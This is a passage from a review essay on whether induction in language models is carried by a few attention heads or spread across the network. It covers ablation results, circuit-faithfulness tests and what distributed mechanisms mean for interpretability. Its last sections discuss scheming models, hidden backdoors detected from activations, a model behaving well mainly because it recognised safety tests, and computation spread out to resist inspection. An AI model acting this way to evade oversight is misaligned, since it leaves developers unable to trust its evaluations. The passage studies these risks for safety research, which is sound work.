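| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Unaffected | Much worse |

General damage can't easily explain this pattern, because each ablation spares the ability that the other one impairs. The model can still copy English words after either ablation because one route is enough.

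When Feucht and colleagues removed the top 32 token heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, Llama-2-7B paraphrased it. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", dropped "not without pleasure" and reordered the rest. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension, a more compact way to build the same list. They compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which a patient may read "canary" as "parrot". They chose 32 because removing that many heads produced paraphrases without ending copying entirely, so the number doesn't measure the size of the token route.

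Their translation experiment suggests that concept heads carry a word's meaning independently of its language. They recorded the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B translated a word, such as the Spanish word for "child", into Italian. They then inserted these outputs into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads, which encode the task, instead changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. The two groups overlap, however, as a single head ranks first in both in each of the Llama models.

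Feucht, Wallace and Bau's *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) gives further evidence that the routes carry different information. They summed the matrices through which the top 80 concept heads read and write, then applied the result to Llama-2-7B's representations of words. Analogies such as "Athens − Greece + China = Beijing" were correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed representations. The token heads' matrices worked better for spelling, as in "coding − code + dance = dancing". Accuracy held up when the researchers reduced the combined matrices from 4,096 dimensions to 256. So the content of each route can be described fairly compactly, even though dozens of heads carry it.

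The routes are less distinct in other models. In OLMo-2-7B, ablating concept heads also made the copying of random tokens worse. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating token heads also made translation worse. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of induction may still be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on far less text than the others. The separation is also weaker for single-token words, where copying the token is nearly the same as copying the word.

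### Random tokens and natural text

Tests on random tokens favour the view that a small set of heads carries induction. They remove grammar, facts and meaning, so the model can succeed only by literal matching, and heads that specialise in it stand out. The narrowest tests usually give the smallest circuits. Xu found the smallest ones with a single matching token, while Wang's long repeated blocks also involve heads that need longer matches. A narrow test doesn't guarantee a small circuit, though, since Venkatesh also used single pairs and needed more than 20 ablations in two Pythia models.

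Natural text mixes induction with other ways of predicting the next word, so tests on it tend to suggest that most of the network takes part. If a model predicts "Francisco" after "San", it may be using an earlier mention, the topic, or facts about cities learned in training. Ablating almost any component can then make predictions worse, and ablating the induction heads may have little effect because the other cues are enough, but neither result would mean that induction itself is distributed.

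Xu's check on web text uses positions where the right next token has already appeared in the context, but it doesn't require the current token to have come before it there. A common word such as "the" would often qualify even where no pattern repeats. Xu concludes that the circuit found on random tokens is the one that performs induction on real text, but the check shows only that the circuit's heads help to predict words that have already occurred.

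Literal induction is also less common in natural text. In Oskin's novels, the token after the last occurrence of the current one received only 1.7% of all attention, not counting attention to uninformative tokens such as the first. The heads involved may still be important. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured how far each head departs from its average behaviour in response to a particular context. When they ranked heads by average departure, those that earlier studies had linked to in-context learning clustered at the top.

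Kapl and colleagues found that ablating induction heads did more harm at later token positions, while the harm from ablating function-vector heads soon levelled off. A test on short passages would therefore underestimate the importance of induction heads.

Results from controlled tasks with meaningful material tend to support the view that induction has a few roles filled by many heads. These tasks take several steps to solve, so researchers have more roles to find. For instance, the reader heads that Gao and Gao describe as "induction heads keyed on a class" come from a task that involves labelling sentences rather than copying them.

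### Whether splitting the behaviour answers the distributed view

Separating the variants answers part of the argument for a distributed mechanism. If a model still copies English after an experimenter removes its token heads, the concept heads may be copying the text, so the result doesn't show that literal copying is spread through the network. The variants also explain some of what heads do beyond strict induction, which Shlegeris considered a serious gap in the standard explanation.

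The variants don't explain the high head counts on random tokens, where there is no meaning to copy. Bajaj and colleagues had to ablate between 25 and 50 heads in Qwen2.5-7B before it stopped copying lists of random letters. Grouping these heads by the length of match they prefer would probably do little to explain the number if they resemble the heads in Mistral, where nearly all the strong heads respond to both short and long matches. Strict copying therefore seems to involve many heads in some models, even when researchers separate it from the other variants.

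However, the variants together need not cover most of the network. Feucht and colleagues used 32 token heads and 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7B, which come to at most 112 of its 1,024 heads, or 11%. The two routes may also need other components, because the remaining heads and all the MLPs were still running.

Olsson and colleagues attributed most in-context learning to induction heads in a broad sense that included matching on similar tokens. If literal and looser matching rely on different heads, a small circuit for literal copying supports much less of that claim.

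Splitting induction into variants can also go too far. If researchers assigned any additional heads they found to a new variant, every circuit would be small by definition. To prevent this, they would have to define each variant by a task before searching for its heads, and then show that removing those heads leaves the other variants intact. Token and concept copying come close to meeting this standard in Llama-2-7B. The evidence on adaptive heads does not, because the ablations removed the static heads too.

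## Results that would count against each view

Most results so far are compatible with at least two of the three views, partly because few experiments started from a prediction that could fail. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) formulated such predictions for circuits in general as statistical tests and applied them to six circuits, including one for induction.

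### Five tests of a circuit

Shi and colleagues define a circuit as a set of connections, each running from one component's output to another's input. They knock out a circuit by ablating only those connections. For induction, they use the log-probability of the right token as the score.

Each test's null hypothesis is rejected only if the data make it implausible. For equivalence, independence and minimality, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the hypothesis is not rejected. For sufficiency and partial necessity, the null hypothesis is that the circuit does not reliably beat random ones, so a circuit passes only if the hypothesis is rejected.

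| Test | Null hypothesis | Induction circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit scores higher than the model on 40–60% of inputs | Fails: it scores higher on 3% |
| Independence | With the circuit knocked out, the model's scores are unrelated to its intact scores | Passes (p = 0.67) |
| Minimality | Removing any connection matters more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant ones | Passes |
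| Sufficiency | The circuit has less than a 90% chance of being more faithful than a random circuit | Passes against random circuits with 30% of the model's connections |
| Partial necessity | Knocking out the circuit has at most a 90% chance of doing more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size | Passes |

The induction circuit did better than the other three circuits that researchers had found in trained models. Two of those three failed the equivalence, independence and minimality tests.

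The circuit failed only the equivalence test, and that failure is weaker evidence against it than it seems. The test counts how often the circuit beats the model, not by how much they differ, so a circuit that was very slightly worse on every input would fail completely. The circuit's pass on the independence test should also count for less, because Shi and colleagues used only 40 sequences and did not check how often the test misses a real relationship.

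A circuit can also pass the minimality test and still be much larger than necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which a network should output the bit x₂. Three of its parts compute v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁ and v₃ = x₁, and the network combines them with XOR, so the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one of these parts makes the output wrong, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is correct on its own. In a language model, a head that raises a logit and another that lowers it could likewise each seem necessary, even though the circuit would still work with both removed.

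The main limitation is that the induction circuit comes from a toy model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. All three views are consistent with a few heads performing induction in such a model, so the result can't distinguish between them. The tests also set no limit on circuit size, so passing them is weak evidence about whether induction can be isolated unless the circuit is small.

Running the same tests on a small circuit in a large model would be more informative. But the results would be hard to interpret, because the score depends on the ablation method, several circuits may pass, and repeated searches may find different circuits.

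### Scores that depend on the ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the GPT-2 circuit for the "Mary and John" task. The circuit's original faithfulness score was 87%, but its median score rose well above 100% when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. The score fell when they ablated at every token position, not just the positions the circuit leaves out, and when they replaced activations with resampled values instead of averages. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%. The seven earlier studies they reviewed had all used different methods.

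Dividing the circuit's average score by the model's average score gives a lower figure than calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging. On single prompts, the percentage can reach tens of thousands. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that such extremes mostly arise when the full model barely prefers the right answer, which makes the divisor close to zero. They don't usually mean that the circuit has missed something important.

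The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny transformer built to calculate what share of the characters so far are "x". The only useful information one of its connections carries is positional, and it is the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection if excluded connections are zero-ablated, but not if they are resampled, because resampling preserves the positional information. Induction has the same ambiguity, since a previous-token head may need positional information to find the token one step back. Whether the parts that supply this information belong to the induction circuit depends on whether finding the previous position counts as part of the task.

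The choice of replacement values can greatly affect the size of the circuit found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used ACDC, a standard search method that goes through a model's connections and removes those that make little difference. On the "Mary and John" task, with the same threshold for removal, ACDC kept an average of 353 connections when the replacement values came from altered prompts and 2,195 when they were zeros.

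### Several circuits for one task

Even with a fixed test, more than one circuit may pass. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs the "Mary and John" task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total, and both always ranked the right name above the wrong one. They shared only 96 connections. Across 20 such searches, 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

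Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no single mechanism. They also argue mathematically that we should expect this, because the number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that many different sets of connections will produce almost the same output.

These circuits may not be independent mechanisms, though. Removing either one from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly the same as guessing between two names, even though more than 90% of the other circuit remained. The few connections they share may be essential, or the circuits may work only when everything around them is set to zero.

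Their smallest circuit suggests the second explanation. It has only three connections, from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value of one head, and from that head to the output, and it is right 86.7% of the time. No connection reaches the head's query or key, so the head presumably attends evenly to all tokens. This head is also one of the two that *Copy Suppression* found to lower the logits of names. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the head would lower "John" more. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a shortcut, and we learn little from it about how the full model does the task.

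A stricter standard also makes circuits more alike. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied the same problem for induction. Each of their sequences has five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model should then predict the target. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, varying how common the words were and running each extraction three times with fresh sequences.

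In Pythia 1.4B, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three repeats, but the circuits worked about equally well on one another's data. The connections found in at least three of the five word-frequency conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. Previous-token heads were over-represented in the part shared by all conditions, and so were induction heads in the three largest models. The circuits therefore look like variations on one mechanism.

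Makou and colleagues do not rule out that the models contain several independent pathways. Ruling this out would require ablating several circuits together. But removing any one circuit left accuracy at or very close to zero, which is hard to reconcile with a complete spare copy elsewhere in the model.

### Variation between searches and between prompts

Some of this variety comes from the search method. ACDC returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it considered the heads within a layer. Wu and colleagues found that another popular method gives different circuits for different samples of the same kind of prompt, and that a more principled way of scoring connections reduces these differences.

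Rephrasing the prompts is harder to deal with, because the model seems to use different circuits for different phrasings. GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement fall into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap. Wu and colleagues found template-dependent circuits for other tasks too, and models trained to have mostly zero weights had the same problem. A circuit built from many templates may therefore combine parts that never work together, which would make a behaviour look more distributed than it is on any one prompt.

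*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found in GPT-2 using sentences about two people had a faithfulness of −0.62 on sentences about three. But it scored only 0.07 on sentences about two people. With that search method, 5% of the connections was too few to perform even the original task, so the failure on sentences about three people is weak evidence that the model uses a different circuit for them.

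In larger models, the answer can depend on how researchers combine the results of several searches. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, trained an adjustable gate on every head of Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and repeated the procedure ten times. On syntax tasks, about a quarter of the heads were helpful by their main measure. About 70% were helpful in at least one run, but fewer than 2% were helpful in all ten. One could use these figures to call the mechanism compact, widely distributed or made of interchangeable parts. Researchers testing induction would need to specify in advance which figure counts.

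### Plotting faithfulness against size

Instead of arguing about one circuit, researchers could find the best circuit at each size and plot how faithfulness rises. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, do this for four other tasks. They use circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100% of the model's connections, and calculate

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

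Here m is the difference between the logits of two competing answers, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the model scores 1. One of their summary measures is the area between the curve and 1, which also penalises circuits that score above 1, as Gao and Gao's 189 heads did.

The following figures are invented to show what the two extremes might look like for induction.

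| Connections kept | Compact curve (invented) | Spread-out curve (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60% | 0% |
| 2% | 95% | 1% |
| 10% | 97% | 6% |
| 30% | 99% | 25% |
| 70% | 100% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the compact curve were right, 98% of the connections would add almost nothing, whereas the spread-out curve implies that even a circuit with almost a third of the connections would approximate the model poorly.

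Makou and colleagues have come closest to measuring such a curve for induction. Their circuits include MLPs and keep at least 80% of the full model's accuracy in all but the smallest model.

| Model | Connections in model | Average share kept | Approximate number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 |
| Pythia 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,400 |
| Pythia 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,500 |
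| Pythia 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 900 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,300 |

The ablation missed an important part of the computation, so the larger models may be further from the compact curve than they appear. The replacement values came from a sequence that differed only in its last five words, the repeated ones. These models read from left to right, so changing those words changes nothing at earlier positions, and an ablated connection there kept its original value. The step that records, at the target's position, which word came before it therefore ran normally whether or not the circuit included it. A better experiment would take replacements from a sequence with the same layout but different words throughout.

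A small share of connections can also involve a large share of the components. Pythia 1.4B has 384 heads and 24 MLPs, so 2,300 connections are enough for five or six per component. Researchers should therefore report how many components a circuit uses as well as how many connections. Tests that keep whole components can hide the difference between the two, because they also keep connections outside the circuit. Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all conditions in Pythia 1.4B. When they restored every other connection leaving the same components, accuracy rose by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

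Circuit size also depends on the faithfulness target. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a model with ordinary training and one trained to resist adversarial inputs on the "Mary and John" task. Their circuits were the same size at 80–85% faithfulness. At 90%, the ordinary model needed 4,000 connections and the other needed 1,000. At 95%, they needed 16,000 and 2,000. Makou's circuits might also have to grow several times larger to reach 95%, so researchers should choose the target before they see the curve.

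The experiment should cover both random tokens and natural text. Each random sequence should contain many pairs, to rule out the even-attention shortcut. The natural-text tests should use repeated patterns where altering the first occurrence makes the model's prediction worse, which excludes cases where other cues are enough to predict the next token. Repeating the experiment with several model sizes and more than one kind of ablation would show whether the shape of the curve is stable.

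Finding a small faithful circuit proves that one exists, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor. Mueller and colleagues test search methods on a model that they trained to contain a known circuit. Researchers could similarly plant a small induction circuit in a large model. A spread-out curve would be much more convincing evidence against a small circuit if the same search reliably found the planted one.

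### What each view rules out

If large models produced the spread-out curve on random tokens, that would count strongly against the view that a small set of heads carries induction, because random tokens are where the view should do best. A simpler experiment could also refute the current version of the view. Researchers could choose a copying task that Pythia 1B performs well, keep Xu's 11 induction and previous-token heads and all the MLPs, and ablate the other 117 heads at every position. If almost no induction remained, the 11 heads would not be enough. Adding two or three missing heads would be a reasonable correction, but if the view needed fifty more, the set would no longer be small.

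The small-circuit view also requires the circuit to be necessary for induction. The view would fail if induction survived the circuit's removal while all the other heads were frozen at their original outputs. Freezing them rules out self-repair, in which other heads compensate for the removed ones.

The compact curve would refute the view that induction needs most of the network if the circuit used few components and the result held on natural text. It would also count against this view if induction survived with most of the MLPs fixed at their average outputs. Makou's results already count against the version that says induction needs most of the network's connections, at least for the final steps of copying random words. They count less against the version that says it needs most of the components, because the circuits could still involve most heads and MLPs.

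The view that many heads fill a few roles is harder to refute because it is compatible with a wide range of circuit sizes, so its testable predictions have to concern how heads can replace one another. Researchers could sort the heads into roles, keep a random half of each group and measure how well the model copies. If the view is right, different halves should do about equally well, and removing all the heads in one role should stop induction. If a few particular heads made nearly all the difference, the small-set view would be a better description. If induction survived the loss of a supposedly essential role, or if most of the important components fitted no role, the proposed roles would be wrong. Gao and Gao's finding that three amplified readers could not replace seventeen others already counts against a strict version in which all members of a group are interchangeable.

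Training models on the same data, varying only their size, would test all three views. The small-set view predicts that the number of heads needed stays roughly constant, while the network-wide view predicts that it grows in proportion to the model. On the third view, that many heads fill a few roles, the number may grow but the roles should stay the same. Training each size several times with different random seeds would show whether the same roles reappear in different heads. If the roles changed from run to run, that would suggest they describe particular models rather than induction in general.

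Venkatesh's comparison of model families was not matched in this way. This matters because the difference between ordinary and adversarial training alone changed the size of a circuit eightfold at the 95% target.

### Findings that fit all three views

Finding a single head with a large effect on induction doesn't favor any of the views. The head could be one of a few that perform all of the induction, the most visible part of a mechanism spread across the network, or the strongest of a large group of heads. A small effect doesn't favor any view either, because other components may duplicate the head's function (redundancy) or compensate when it is ablated (self-repair).

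Comparisons with random ablations have a similar limitation. Xu's matched controls, for example, help show that the selected heads are special, but not that they are enough. In another example, *Attention as a Routing Graph*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) traced strong attention links backwards from the answer and disabled them. In GPT-2 small, disabling an average of 71 links lowered the correct token's logit by 4.42, while disabling the same number of random links lowered it by 0.09. The effect was smaller but still clear in GPT-2 medium and Pythia 410M.

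Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that part of the gap arises because their chosen links carry much more attention than random ones. Even a perfectly matched control would not settle the dispute, because under all three views some links should matter far more than others.

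## What a distributed implementation would mean for mechanistic interpretability

If better experiments showed that no small subgraph of a large model carries induction, researchers would have to reconsider what they can expect to learn about behaviours that matter more for safety, such as deception.

### Induction as a test case

Induction should be among the easiest behaviors to isolate in a large model. The rule fits in one sentence, researchers can generate unlimited test sequences with known answers, and they had worked out a mechanism in small models before looking for it in larger ones. Induction is also the standard example of a circuit, and Barez and colleagues use induction heads as a case study in three chapters of their survey. If researchers can't isolate induction, they seem unlikely to isolate deception, for which they have no simple rule or clean test.

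This inference assumes that the simplest behaviours are the easiest to isolate, but a behaviour's usefulness may matter as much as its simplicity. Repetition is so common in text that training pressure favours keeping every head that makes induction slightly better or faster to learn. Singh's small transformer learned several induction heads when one was nearly enough. A behaviour that helps on one text in a million gets much less of this pressure and might end up in only a few components. Induction would then be a misleading example, because it would be unusually spread out for such a simple behaviour.

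On the other hand, a rare behaviour can rely on many components that other behaviours also use. In the dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues, Nanda expected factual knowledge to involve many MLP layers, and expected deception to split into many subtle features that blend into the model's general understanding of social situations. Failure to isolate induction should therefore somewhat lower expectations of isolating harder behaviours, but it would be far from conclusive. Success would be even weaker evidence about harder behaviours, since they probably take more steps.

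### The argument for explaining 99%

Even a circuit that reproduces most of a behaviour may not be good enough. Greenblatt argued in the 2023 dialogue that explanations of large models need to account for about 99% of performance, where 0% is a predictor that uses only the frequencies of words or word pairs and 100% is the full model. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text would predict no better than the older GPT-3.5, but wanted to double-check the figure.

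Some invented losses show how this works. Say the crude predictor has a loss of 5.00, the older model 2.06 and the newer model 2.00. The older model then achieves

(5.00 − 2.06) / (5.00 − 2.00) = 98%

of the newer model's improvement over the crude predictor. An explanation that recovers 90% has a loss of 2.30, which is worse than the older model's. It may therefore contain nothing that distinguishes the newer model, and any dangerous new ability could be in the missing 10%.

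The argument applies to induction only indirectly, because two-layer models can do induction and so it isn't one of the abilities that distinguish a new generation of models. But Redwood's best detailed explanation reached only 89% in a two-layer model, and Gao and Gao's circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin at best. If methods fall this far short on simple behaviours, they are a long way from explaining 99% of an entire large model.

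Nanda found the argument compelling but doubted that average loss is the right measure. GPT-4 may be better mainly because it gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than because it is 1% better everywhere. Nanda recalled that *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* had found something like this in much smaller models, where the larger of them predicted more tokens almost perfectly. If so, an explanation that covered those crucial cases could be valuable even if its average loss was poor.

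Arthur Conmy, another interpretability researcher, argued in a comment on the dialogue that an explanation's performance on all text doesn't matter if researchers judge it on a narrow task. Greenblatt agreed that explaining 80% of GPT-4's performance on a task would reveal something new if GPT-3.5 did only half as well on it. But he expected this to be much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text, because success on a difficult task is more sensitive to small errors.

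Shlegeris proposed an experiment in which researchers choose a task that a large model does far better than a small one, add their explanation of the large model to the small one, and see whether this closes 80% of the gap. Nanda restated it as a search for a small subgraph of the large model that preserves 80% of its advantage. Shlegeris objected that even if only a few heads mattered, researchers would still have to show that they had correctly described what those heads do. The same would apply to a small induction circuit.

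Nanda's best example of an explained component was the head in GPT-2 small described in *Copy Suppression*. The general account of that head recovered 77% of its effect on ordinary text, and a more specific account recovered 30–40%. Nanda thought 99% would be an unrealistic standard for any real model, because models are probably big stacks of dull heuristics that interact in messy ways. He admitted that there would be much less reason for optimism if interpretability needed 99%.

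### Sparse or complete

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had argued that interpretability should look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines an outcome. In a comment on the dialogue, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that circuit-finding already tries to do this but that succeeding is hard. He said researchers had not recovered 99% of the loss, even for parts of a model's behaviour, with an explanation that was still meaningfully sparse. To meet the 99% standard with existing methods, they had to include a large fraction of the model.

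Shah guessed that this reflects real messiness in models and that better methods won't remove it. Wentworth expected that they would, because current methods are primitive. Most of the later results in ordinary models fit Shah's description of the problem, but they don't show who is right about its cause. A circuit may have to grow several times larger to gain a few points of faithfulness, as in the study of adversarial training, but a poor search method could cause this even if a compact circuit existed.

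Shah remained optimistic about interpretability despite this, because Shah wasn't convinced that useful work requires 99%. Whether it does depends on what the explanation is for.

### Explaining a behaviour

An explanation in terms of populations of heads can still be good. Knowing that Qwen3-4B has readers and brakes lets Gao and Gao predict what happens when an example changes class, or when they ablate all the brakes. For many scientific purposes, being able to make these predictions matters more than having a complete list of heads.

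Describing a role that many heads share is a weaker basis for predicting behaviour in unusual situations, since each head may also do something else. Even thorough explanations can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers tried to explain small networks, far simpler than a language model, that were trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team proposed an algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete.

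### Monitoring

Monitoring probably suffers least if mechanisms are distributed, because it needs a reliable signal but not a full account of the signal's source. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. If fifty heads write the same information in one direction of the residual stream, a probe can read that direction even if no one knows which heads wrote to it. Barez and colleagues describe research in which models with deliberately hidden bad behaviour passed ordinary tests but could be identified from their activations.

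However, a probe may pick up the wrong signal. In the comments on the dialogue, interpretability researcher Sam Marks gave the example of a model that represents both "this is true" and "humans believe this", where the two agree on every statement that researchers can label. A probe trained on these statements could track either. Researchers might tell them apart by checking which signal depends on the model's reasoning about people, but this requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

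Marks gave the example of an image classifier that had confused types of bird with their backgrounds. Researchers worked out roughly which heads dealt with location and ablated them, which made the classifier rely on the birds instead. Greenblatt suspected this worked because the task was easy enough for the model to do even with a substantial part of it removed. He feared that researchers looking for truth in a model might find 30,000 features that all look somewhat like it, with many weak connections between them and no clear way to choose. A monitor needs only a direction in the model's activations, but if the mechanism behind that direction is diffuse, it will be hard to know what the monitor is detecting.

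### Editing and removal

Researchers can suppress a behaviour without a small circuit, but it takes more care. Removing only a few of many redundant heads may have no effect, so they would have to remove most of the heads or find a direction that all of the heads depend on.

Methods for editing facts have moved in a similar direction. Barez and colleagues describe an early method, ROME, that finds the MLP most responsible for a fact and makes a small change to its weights. ROME and its successor MEMIT had substantial side effects on the model's other abilities. More recent methods such as AlphaEdit have far fewer, because they use the limited set of directions in which models represent knowledge. PISCES erases a whole concept by identifying features related to it and editing all the MLP vectors that strongly express those features. It reduced accuracy on the targeted concepts to near chance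 while preserving general ability, and it doesn't require the concept to be in one place.

Induction would be harder to erase this way because it isn't tied to any particular subject. The directions it uses probably serve many other purposes, and when Wang deleted two of them, this damaged much more than copying.

Proving that a behaviour is gone is much harder than suppressing it. Barez and colleagues warn that developers might claim to have completely removed a deceptive circuit when a backup pathway has taken over. They also note that concept erasure can fail without any sign, leaving abilities that certain prompts still bring out. If behaviours in large models typically have many redundant parts, a successful test after an edit is weak evidence that the behaviour has been removed.

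### Ruling out hidden mechanisms

A distributed implementation would most hinder efforts to show that a model does *not* have a dangerous mechanism. If researchers have examined 30% of a model's computation and found no deception, it could still be in the other 70%. Nanda thought that ruling out deception by listing every feature of a model would require something like 99.9% coverage. Identifying a population or a direction doesn't provide that coverage, because each describes only a mechanism that somebody has already found.

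In the dialogue, Greenblatt argued that even explaining all of a model might not rule out scheming, in which the model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. If researchers turned the whole model into a huge program in which every line made sense, the lines could still interact in unforeseen ways that amounted to scheming. Greenblatt therefore doubted that interpretability would ever reduce the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten. Finding evidence that a model *is* scheming could be much easier, because a single convincing example might be enough.

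A distributed mechanism would be easier to detect by random sampling. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, asked how much of a scheming model would be "in on the scheming". If at least 1% of its circuits were recognisably different from those of an honest model, examining several hundred at random should normally reveal the problem. With 300 circuits, the chance of missing every suspicious one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Similarly, someone who examined 100 random heads in Qwen3-4B would find about eight of its roughly ninety readers on average, but would have about a 76% chance of missing all three heads of a three-head circuit.

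However, this works only if researchers can recognise one part of the mechanism. Each of Gao and Gao's readers has so little effect alone that an inspector could easily dismiss it. Barez and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models will learn to spread computation over many components because this makes it harder to inspect. They recommend that researchers make narrower claims, such as that they found no deception circuit among the highest-scoring 10% of components and connections.

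### Better units and sparser models

Someone who wants complete explanations can respond to distributed mechanisms by changing the units of analysis. Sparse autoencoders were the most popular attempt to do this, and the dialogue prompted a useful argument about whether their features are the units a model uses.

Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, imagined a model that draws animals. Its first half turns a request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and length of tail, and its second half draws whatever the numbers describe. A sparse autoencoder applied to the second half might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", even though that half does not use those categories. The features would match real patterns in the data but do little to explain how the model computes the drawing.

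A commenter called nostalgebraist replied that language models differ from this example because they can do a huge number of tasks but need only a few at a time, so a sparse description suits them better. Marks and colleagues had also trained sparse autoencoders on a small Pythia model after randomising its weights, and most of the features followed no obvious pattern. The features of the trained model looked much better, so the method must pick up something the model has learned.

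Bushnaq's objection seems particularly relevant to induction. The separate induction units for "you" and for last names may describe the kinds of text in which copying occurs better than the mechanism that copies.

Training models to have mostly zero weights avoids some of these problems but takes much more compute. Researchers at Google DeepMind see no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for the most capable models.

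### The pragmatic turn

The same researchers have responded by changing their goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The obstacles they listed include self-repair, which prevents ablations from giving clean results, and superposition, especially across layers. Both also make induction hard to isolate. Nanda's view had already been changing. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarised the change as going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

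The team now judges methods by whether they help with a concrete task that stands in for a longer-term safety goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on a set of existing safety tests. This was misleading, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction worked at least as well as anything from sparse autoencoders, and researchers got it from a single pair of contrasting prompts without needing to know which components produced the model's awareness of being tested.

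This is good evidence that partial understanding can help find a problem, but it doesn't show that partial understanding can rule one out. The intervention only partly suppressed the model's awareness, so the true rate could be higher than 8%. It could also be lower, because an intervention can cause bad behaviour as a side effect. Nanda and his colleagues regard checking for this as a central difficulty.

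The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is a better argument for practical tests. The researchers spent much of 2024 reducing the error in these tools' reconstructions of activations, but found it hard to say what a given amount of error meant. They learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built from interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. Circuit research has a similar problem, because it is unclear what anyone could do with a circuit that is 90% faithful but not with one that is 80% faithful.

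A commenter on the post objected that it's nearly impossible to foresee how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues accept curiosity-driven research, but they want researchers to limit the time they spend on it and then test what they have learned on a task. They also think ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several, judged by the same practical standard.

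Others still argue for aiming at full understanding. Barez and colleagues cite Leo Gao, who favours starting with loose measures of whether a circuit is faithful and adopting stricter ones as methods improve. Proponents argue that only full understanding can rule out hidden failures. They seem right that the pragmatic approach offers no other way to do this, but full understanding may not be achievable.

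### Where the field stands in late 2026

Leading interpretability teams are moving towards uses that can work even if mechanisms are distributed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al.), published in September 2025, reviews the field's unsolved problems and was written jointly by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and many other organisations. Nanda and Jack Lindsey, who both co-wrote the review, have since announced that their teams are no longer focusing mainly on complete explanations.

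Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations and investigating the causes of misbehaviour. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable as a safeguard. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

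The practical approach is also unproven. Barez and colleagues consider the claim that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer largely untested. They report that current tools for reading activations, such as models trained to answer questions about another model's internal state, have not clearly helped AI agents that investigate other models. Agents that only send prompts and study the answers are an alternative that needs few resources, and they work the same way however many attention heads a behaviour involves.
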